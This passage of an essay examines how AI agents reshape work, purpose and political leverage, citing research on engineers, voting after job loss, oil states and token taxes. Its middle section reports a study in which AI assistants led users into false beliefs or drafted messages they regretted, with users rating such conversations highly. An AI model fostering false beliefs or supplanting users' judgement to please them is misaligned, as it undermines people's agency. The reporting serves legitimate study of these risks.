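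One anonymous engineer seems to have much less choice in his work. He called his new role "soul-sucking", according to TechSpot's *Engineer says Claude Code has made his job "soul-sucking"* (2026), which describes workers spending twelve-hour days pressing enter.

People who write about their jobs online may be unusually unhappy or unusually attached to coding. Russo (2026), in *Out of Place in My Own Work*, interviewed 21 engineers in different roles and organisations and found several of the same problems, which concerned professional identity, concentration, ethical standards, how engineers justify using AI's solutions, recognition and collaboration within teams, and the meaning of the work. So few interviews can't show how common each problem is, but the trouble with recognition and collaboration suggests that an engineer who keeps her job and salary could still lose some of the status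 and social contact on Jahoda's list.

It is less clear what exhausts these engineers. In *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists*, Bilić Arar (2026) argues that engineers who have become reviewers burn out because their identity is changing, not because of their workload. Smith's account suggests both matter, because she grieves for her old job and is also worn out by how much she has to read.

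Aaron Horwath, who directs AI operations at a technology company, sees similar unhappiness well beyond engineering. In *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?* (2026), he meets a man on a train who drones through a call about profit margins and then happily takes out his knitting. Horwath suspects that many office workers are realising their work may always have been pointless. But in the survey of 2023 and 2024, only one British worker in twenty rarely or never felt useful. If many more feel useless now, AI has probably changed their work or how they see it.

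### Approving work and taking part in it

An experiment can separate the effect of approving an AI's work from the effect of using AI at all. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students each write a 1,000-word story without AI. The next day, each student wrote another story with ChatGPT 3.5 under one of three randomly assigned arrangements.

| Arrangement | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
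|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation | AI, with the student approving or rejecting | AI, with the student approving or rejecting |
| Human creativity | Student alone | AI, with the student approving or rejecting |
| Copilot | Student and AI together | Student and AI together |

The students who only approved or rejected were the least satisfied, and their stories were less varied as a group. On a seven-point scale, the change in quality from the first day to the second was 0.43 points worse for them than for the copilot group. Students who had written well on their own suffered most, since they had little chance to use their ability. All three groups took about equally long, so only approving or rejecting didn't save time.

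The approvers could reject anything the AI wrote, but that evidently didn't make up for having no part in the ideas. Students who planned their own stories avoided the clearest losses, even though the AI did the drafting. The arrangements were stricter than in most real jobs, because approvers were forbidden to suggest ideas. ChatGPT 3.5 was also far weaker than current models, so a better model might eliminate the loss of quality. Approvers might still be less satisfied, because a better draft leaves them with even less to do.

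Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that working with generative AI improved people's performance but reduced their intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake. People who enjoy a task less may practise it less, which is one way delegation could lead to a loss of skill. Hosanagar and Ahn's students used AI for only one session, which is too short to show whether their writing would deteriorate.

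Other research finds gains when people stay actively involved in the work. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* linked working with AI to greater engagement, through more meaningful work and more creative confidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked directly with the AI, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. A review, *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, argues that people who can choose how to use AI may reorganise their work around the parts they find most interesting, while those whose employer builds it into a rigid workflow may just comply. Workers who like their jobs may also be more willing to try AI, so the links between AI use and engagement don't prove that AI caused the improvement.

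Employers could apply these findings fairly cheaply. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that software should prompt a worker for her own ideas before it drafts anything, and let her mark the stages she wants to do herself. But under the kind of pressure Smith describes, a worker who marked too many stages would fall behind her colleagues.

### When an assistant replaces someone's judgement

Outside work, people delegate decisions about relationships, health and politics to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, studied what happens to people's control over such decisions. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't match those values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear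 a forest.

| Form of disempowerment | What could happen in the forest example | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate beliefs | An assistant leads her to think the forest is degraded scrubland | 0.048% |
| Value judgements that aren't her own | An assistant pressures her into ranking economic needs above the forest | None detected |
| Actions that don't match her values | She is short of time and submits an AI-written comment that misstates her view | 0.018% |

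Asking for advice or losing a skill doesn't by itself reduce a person's agency. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to go where she wants. Losing a skill reduces her agency only if she needs it to see the world accurately, judge what she cares about or act on that judgment.

The researchers had AI models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In a test, more than 95% of the main model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Because a conversation rarely reveals what somebody values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In a severe case, an assistant might confirm a delusion, or a user might hand over many decisions in different parts of life. The most common kind of severe potential was for inaccurate beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations,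 or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or society, but in under 1% of those about software. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages, including the emojis and how many hours to wait, and seem to have sent them as written. Some later regretted it and told the assistant things like "it wasn't me". The figures in the table are probably too low, because most people who regret a message don't go back to tell the chatbot.

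Users tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs. They were below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had judged or acted against their own values. So a company that trained its assistant purely to please users might teach it to take over their judgement. The researchers tested one of the models of human preferences that Anthropic uses in training and found that it did little to encourage or discourage such responses.

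Potential disempowerment also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the assistants had changed, because users trusted them more, or because users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

*Who's in Charge?* connects these private cases to gradual disempowerment through competition. Suppose an advertising agency's staff let an assistant decide what each campaign should say, and the campaigns stop reflecting what the staff think is right. If this makes the agency faster and cheaper, it will win clients from agencies whose staff still decide for themselves. As this happened elsewhere, more of the economy and culture would express values that nobody involved had chosen. People would still have their jobs at this stage. If agents later replaced them, they would have fewer ways to influence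 these institutions, even if they regained their own judgement.

The weakest part of this argument is the step from private life to paid work. The highest rates come from conversations about relationships, where people aren't competing for customers, and the lowest come from technical work. But the low rates for software are partly a result of the method. The researchers filtered out purely technical uses and scored help with technical tasks as leaving the user in full control. The study therefore can't show whether an engineer who accepts thousands of lines of code a day still controls what she builds. The researchers also analyzed conversations one at a time, so they couldn't follow anyone whose reliance grew over months.

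### Whether supervisors are really in control

People's feelings are a poor guide to how much agency they keep when they delegate to AI. Smith is unhappy, but her decisions determine what her software does. Many users in *Who's in Charge?* were pleased with conversations in which they may have given up control. An employer who asked them all how they felt might conclude that Smith needed more agency and the chatbot users had plenty.

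A better test is whether the outcome would change if the supervisor disagreed. She needs enough time to look and the ability to notice when something is wrong. Suppose agents make 200 changes to a program every day, four of which contain serious errors, and an engineer has time to read 20 properly. If she picks them at random and spots every error in them, she will catch about one serious error in ten. She can do better by concentrating on the riskiest changes or by having other agents check the rest, but if she relies on those agents, she has to trust their judgement about what deserves her attention.

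suzyahyah expects that engineers will eventually be unable to read the code their agents write, except perhaps the person who started the project. Unlike navigating by the stars, reading code is a skill a supervisor would still need, because she has to judge the agents' work. Without it, she could still test whether the program did what she asked, but she might miss a flaw that the tests didn't cover. People who learn the trade by supervising agents may never learn to read code at all.

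Supervising AI agents can therefore preserve a person's real agency. Someone like Rinaldi can gain agency, because he chooses the goal and can build things that were once beyond him. A person who approves finished work all day, without the time or knowledge to reject it, keeps little more than the appearance of agency. Many jobs will fall between these two, and competition will tend to push them towards approval because careful checking is slow. Employers could measure this shift by planting errors in the agents' work and counting how many their supervisors notice. A supervisor who misses most of them has little control over the agents, even if she feels responsible for everything they do.

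## Whether people without work lose their political influence

People without work could lose political influence by taking less part in public life, for example if they become too discouraged to vote. They could also lose the leverage that comes from being needed as workers and taxpayers, so the government could ignore them even if they vote. Researchers can measure withdrawal from public life fairly well, but the evidence on leverage comes mainly from history and from states that depend on oil revenue.

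### Voting after losing a job

In the 2024 US election, 65.7% of private-sector employees voted, compared with just over half of unemployed people, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans voted in 2024?* (2025). The gap exaggerates the effect of losing a job, because unemployed people tend to be younger and less educated, and younger and less educated people vote less anyway.

Upward and Wright (2024), in *Income shocks, political support and voting behaviour*, dealt with this problem by following British workers for up to ten years after they were dismissed or made redundant. They gave more weight to comparison workers who resembled the job losers in pay, type of work and past voting. The table shows how much more often job losers said they had not voted than the comparison workers did.

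| Time from job loss to election | Compared with all other workers (percentage points) | Compared with similar workers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 3 to 6 years | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Over 6 years | 4.3 | −0.2 |

Only the 3.4 in the last column is clearly different from zero. About a quarter of the sample said they had not voted, so job loss raised non-voting by roughly a seventh for a couple of years. People who lost their jobs still earned over 20% less than other workers ten years later, but their well-being recovered within four. Whether they vote therefore seems to follow their well-being more closely than their pay. Many had also found new jobs by the time their well-being recovered, which might not be possible if agents did most of the work.

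The effect is much larger among young people. *Doubly disadvantaged* (Azzollini, 2023) used the same British surveys and found that unemployment lowered turnout by 5% of a standard deviation on average and by 21% at age 20, with no clear effect after 35. If three quarters of people normally vote, these figures correspond to about two percentage points on average and nine at age 20. The first spell of unemployment lowered turnout the most, and among people under 35 the effect lasted up to five years. *Unemployment, workplace socialization, and electoral participation* (Österman and Brännlund, 2023) studied Swedish records of nine elections between 1970 and 2018 and also found a modest fall in turnout, mainly among young people.

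Voting is partly a habit, which a 20-year-old has not yet formed. A workplace can help her form it, because colleagues talk about politics and unions teach people how to run a meeting or argue a case. In the Swedish study, as Azzollini describes it, unemployment reduced turnout less among people whose former colleagues had voted at high rates. A 25-year-old who had never had a job would have no colleagues to learn from, though a college or a club might also help her form the habit.

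Job loss also affects public life between elections. Azzollini reviews studies in which people who had been unemployed trusted other people and politicians less and took less part in social activities. In the United States, people who had lost a job were still less socially engaged well afterwards. Political organisations draw on this trust and participation, so measuring turnout alone could underestimate the damage.

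### Why retired people vote

Citizens can stay politically active without working, as many retired people do. USAFacts reports that 74.7% of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, the highest rate of any age group. But people that age have had decades to form the habit of voting, so the figure doesn't show how retirement affects turnout. Norwegian voting records are more informative because they follow individuals from one election to the next. Turnout did not clearly change when people retired, except among local government employees, whose turnout fell by about seven percentage points. Perhaps they had voted partly because the winners would be their employers.

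If a personal stake in the result helps bring people to the polls, people living on a basic income would have a strong reason to vote, since the government would set their income. But retirees learned to vote while they were working, and a young person on a basic income would have to learn another way.

### When many people lose their jobs together

People without work seem to withdraw from politics less where joblessness is common. In *The Scar Effects of Unemployment on Electoral Participation*, Azzollini analysed surveys from 26 European countries and found that people with long spells of past unemployment were 9% less likely to vote than others. The gap grew to as much as 13% in regions with low unemployment, which fits the norm account.

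In the United States, losing a job can even make people more likely to vote. *Does Unemployment Make People More Likely to Vote* (Washington Monthly, 2012) describes a comparison of people who lost their jobs in the four weeks before an election with people who lost theirs in the four weeks after it. The two groups should differ only in whether they had lost their jobs by polling day. In areas with high unemployment, job loss made people more likely to vote, perhaps because they saw it as a public problem that the government should fix.

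People who keep their jobs may respond as well. Charles and Stephens (2012), in *Employment, Wages and Voter Turnout*, found that turnout in American elections for governor and Congress rose when local wages and employment fell, but turnout for president did not change. They think people with less work follow the news more and so know more about the candidates.

These results are compatible with the British evidence. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 voters lose their jobs, and their turnout falls by three percentage points while everyone else's rises by one. The town loses three votes and gains nine, so turnout goes up even though the people who lost their jobs vote less.

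Announcements of mass layoffs have a different effect. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) uses about 85,000 of the advance layoff notices that US law requires from larger employers. It compares counties where employers had announced large layoffs with similar counties in the same state. In a county with 20,000 adult citizens, its estimates imply 64 fewer Republican votes and 36 more Democratic ones, a net loss of 28 votes. The shift came mostly from changes in who voted, as hardly anyone switched parties. The announcements had no detectable effect on who won.

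Some people who lose their jobs do more than vote. Barros and Schmeißer matched Brazilian employment records with lists of party members and local candidates, and found that people who lost their jobs were more likely to join a party and stand for the local council. People who were eligible for unemployment benefit were also more likely to join a party, which suggests that having time and some money makes it easier to take part in politics. Some may have joined because they hoped to get a public-sector job, and that motive would disappear if AI agents did those jobs too.

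Mass joblessness therefore probably wouldn't empty the polling stations. The greater risk is that young people who never start work also never start voting.

### What workers won by being needed

Even a very active electorate may have little power if the people who run the economy and the state don't need it. Workers have won political rights by withholding their labour. In April 1893, Belgian workers held a general strike for the vote, and within days parliament extended it to all men aged 25 and over. Richer and better-educated men still got extra votes, and a second general strike in 1902 failed to end that system.

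People have also won the vote without stopping work. New Zealand's women won theirs in the same year as the Belgian men, after a campaign of mass petitions, though the politicians they petitioned already answered to voters, including many of the women's husbands and fathers. People without jobs in a functioning democracy might be able to do the same, but it would be much harder if their government no longer answered to any voters.

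Being useful to employers doesn't guarantee workers a share of economic gains. Between about 1790 and 1830, British output per worker grew rapidly while real wages stagnated, a period that economists call Engels' Pause. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, attribute the stagnation to workers' lack of bargaining power. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology brings broad prosperity only if it makes workers more productive and workers can claim a share of the gains. Factory owners needed workers but didn't have to bargain with them as a group for much of the period, because Parliament had banned trade unions.

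This history gives some support to Moscrop's fear, in *Work, Well-Being, and the Prospect of Job Extinction*, that AI could take away the power workers need to resist losing their work. Belgian employers could not replace a whole workforce in a week, as a company with enough computing power could. But workers in the past had to win the vote as well as wages. People in most rich countries already have the vote, so they would have to defend it.

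### What oil does to governments

A government funded by oil can pay its officials and soldiers without taxing many wages, so oil states are the closest existing case to a government funded by AI. Many studies have found that autocracies with more oil are less likely to become democracies. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that lasting differences between countries with and without oil could explain the pattern. They compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no sign that resources had hindered democracy.

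Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that the effect began only around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil and gas per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

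They also found a mistake in how Haber and Menaldo had interpreted the histories of 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Most of these countries had become more democratic, but that does not rule out harm from oil. If oil states gain two points on a scale of democracy while other countries gain five, oil may still have held the oil states back.

Andersen and Ross attribute the timing to a change in who received the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and rulers suddenly had large incomes that did not depend on taxpayers. They could then keep taxes low and reward their supporters. On this account, oil harms democracy only when the profits go to the government.

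Other research suggests that the effect depends on the country. Ahmadov's (2013) meta-analysis, *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, but the link varied between regions and with countries' institutions. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Brooks and Kurtz's review of the debate, *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, describes another possibility, that oil stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has. In a study of 100 developing countries, Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found signs of a resource curse when they left out earlier democratic institutions.

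Guyana is a recent test of the theory. ExxonMobil found large oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and oil now provides more than 37% of government revenue. The government delayed an election and then refused for five months to accept defeat in 2020, which seemed to fit the theory. But Swenson and Schmoll (2026) point out in *Ballots over Barrels* that this happened before oil production had fully begun. They blame ethnic divisions, winner-take-all elections and parties with little commitment to democracy, all of which are older than the oil. Guyana has had large oil revenues for only a few years, though, so it is too early to rule out later harm to its democracy.

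Swenson and Schmoll describe established democracies such as Norway as immune to the curse. This is encouraging for rich democracies, but Norway shows only that a democracy can handle a large unearned income, not that it can survive without depending on its citizens' labour. The Norwegian state has always needed its people to work. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and its nurses, teachers and engineers can still strike.

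AI could give rulers more independence than oil does, because it could do the job of a police officer who refuses an order, which oil money can't. But AI might give governments less independence in another respect, because a government can seize oil wells, while a company can move its computing to another country. Countries without a leading AI company might resemble the oil states of the 1950s, with foreign firms collecting the profits.

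### Taxes and shared ownership

Irwin and colleagues want governments to prepare for the loss of taxes on wages. They use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from such taxes:

largest labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is the workers' share. ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income, but only 9.5% when they receive 10%, and about 1% when they receive 1%.

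As a replacement, Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers commonly charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a developer that billed a customer $100 would owe $10 to the country where the customer was, so Greece or Argentina would receive revenue even if the data centre was in America. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't, the developer would pay a standard rate for that type of model, and inspectors would examine the model itself only as a last resort.

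The tax would be hard to enforce. Irwin and colleagues accept that nobody can yet reliably verify token counts from outside, and that companies running open models on their own machines could avoid the tax. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, so they suggest that groups of countries should act together.

The token tax may not protect citizens' influence. Irwin and colleagues warn that a state funded mainly by taxing AI capital would lose its reason to look after people, but a token tax would raise much the same kind of revenue. They would also exempt AI that one business buys from another. An insurer could replace its claims department with agents and pay no tax on their tokens, so the tax would do little to keep workers in jobs that give them leverage.

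The tax depends on people buying AI services, but this gives little power to those who live on government payments. Suppose a woman receives £1,000 a month this way and spends £300 of it on AI services. With a 10% tax included in the price, the treasury gets back about £27 of its own money. If she stopped buying, the government could cut her payment by £27 and be no worse off.

Public ownership of AI companies would bring governments more money, but it could also weaken democracy. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to hold back democracy when governments took over the profits. Their research is about oil, mostly in countries that were not democracies, so a public AI fund in Norway might be safe. In a weak democracy, such a fund could give the ruling party an income that voters and taxpayers could not withhold.

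A citizens' dividend would pass the profits on to individuals. It could make people less likely to withdraw from politics, since a secure income gives them more time for it and more freedom to criticise. It would do less to preserve their leverage over the government if ministers could cut it in any budget. A stronger version would give every citizen shares in the company that carry votes and cannot be sold. The government would then have to raise its revenue by taxing citizens' income.

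| Arrangement | Effect on withdrawal | Effect on leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Could pay for a secure income | Replaces taxes on wages but not the need for workers |
| Government owns AI companies | Depends on how it spends the profits | Could make the government less dependent on citizens |
| Government pays a dividend it can cut | Helps while it lasts | Little |
| Citizens own voting shares they can't sell | Provides income and a reason to take part | Some, through company votes and taxes on citizens' income |

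Even shared ownership would give citizens less leverage than the ability to strike. A nurse can stop working tomorrow, but ten million small shareholders would have to agree on whom to elect to a board and rely on courts to enforce the result. A government could also seize the shares, as many governments seized oil companies' assets in the 1970s. Shared ownership would therefore protect citizens best where they already had enough power to defend their rights as shareholders.

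### Whether lost purpose makes people easier to disempower

Losing political leverage and withdrawing from public life might reinforce each other. People who feel useless after losing their jobs may withdraw, as in Marienthal, where club membership collapsed along with employment. They may then fail to oppose the next loss of power, such as the automation of the police, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would meet less resistance the further it went.

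The studies of job loss and voting described above do not test this directly, because they don't measure whether a loss of purpose caused the change in turnout. Retirees are indirect evidence against such an effect. In the pooled surveys on Jahoda's functions, they had lost somewhat more collective purpose than unemployed people had, yet older Americans vote more than any other age group, so people can evidently feel less useful and still defend their interests. Azzollini suggests other reasons why unemployed people withdraw, including shame, lack of money and the belief that politicians won't respond. Shame might ease if joblessness were widespread, and a secure income might ease the lack of money, but the belief that politicians won't respond would get stronger if people really had lost their leverage.

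Joblessness could also make people angry enough to resist. Eurofound (2024), an EU research agency, reports that protest in Europe rises with unemployment. It found that political participation rose with unemployment in continental Europe and Ireland, but not in the Nordic countries, the western Mediterranean or central and eastern Europe. Anger therefore doesn't always lead to lasting political activity.

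Voters who lose their jobs become slightly less likely to support the governing party. Upward and Wright found that its support fell by two to three percentage points among people who lost their jobs and stayed lower for years. If half the electorate lost their jobs and reacted the same way, the governing party would lose between 1 and 1.5 points overall, which could decide a close election. Mass job losses might provoke a much stronger reaction, because people would be more likely to blame the government. In Britain, people who lost their jobs did not turn to fringe parties. They were more hostile to the European Union than other workers, but most of that difference existed before they lost their jobs.

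People who fear automation seem to respond to it differently from people it has already displaced. Upward and Wright describe a study by Kurer (2020) that followed people in three European countries who worked in routine occupations, which machines threaten most. Those who kept their jobs moved towards right-wing populist parties, while those who lost them moved towards traditional left-wing parties or stopped supporting any party. The study predates AI agents, which also threaten lawyers and programmers, who may react differently.

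If the same pattern held for AI, opposition might be loudest while most people still had jobs and the leverage to demand shares or legal limits on automation. But a populist party might turn that anger against immigrants or trade instead, and leave the ownership of AI unchanged. By the time most people had lost their jobs, some would be protesting and others would have given up, but neither group could win concessions by refusing to work.
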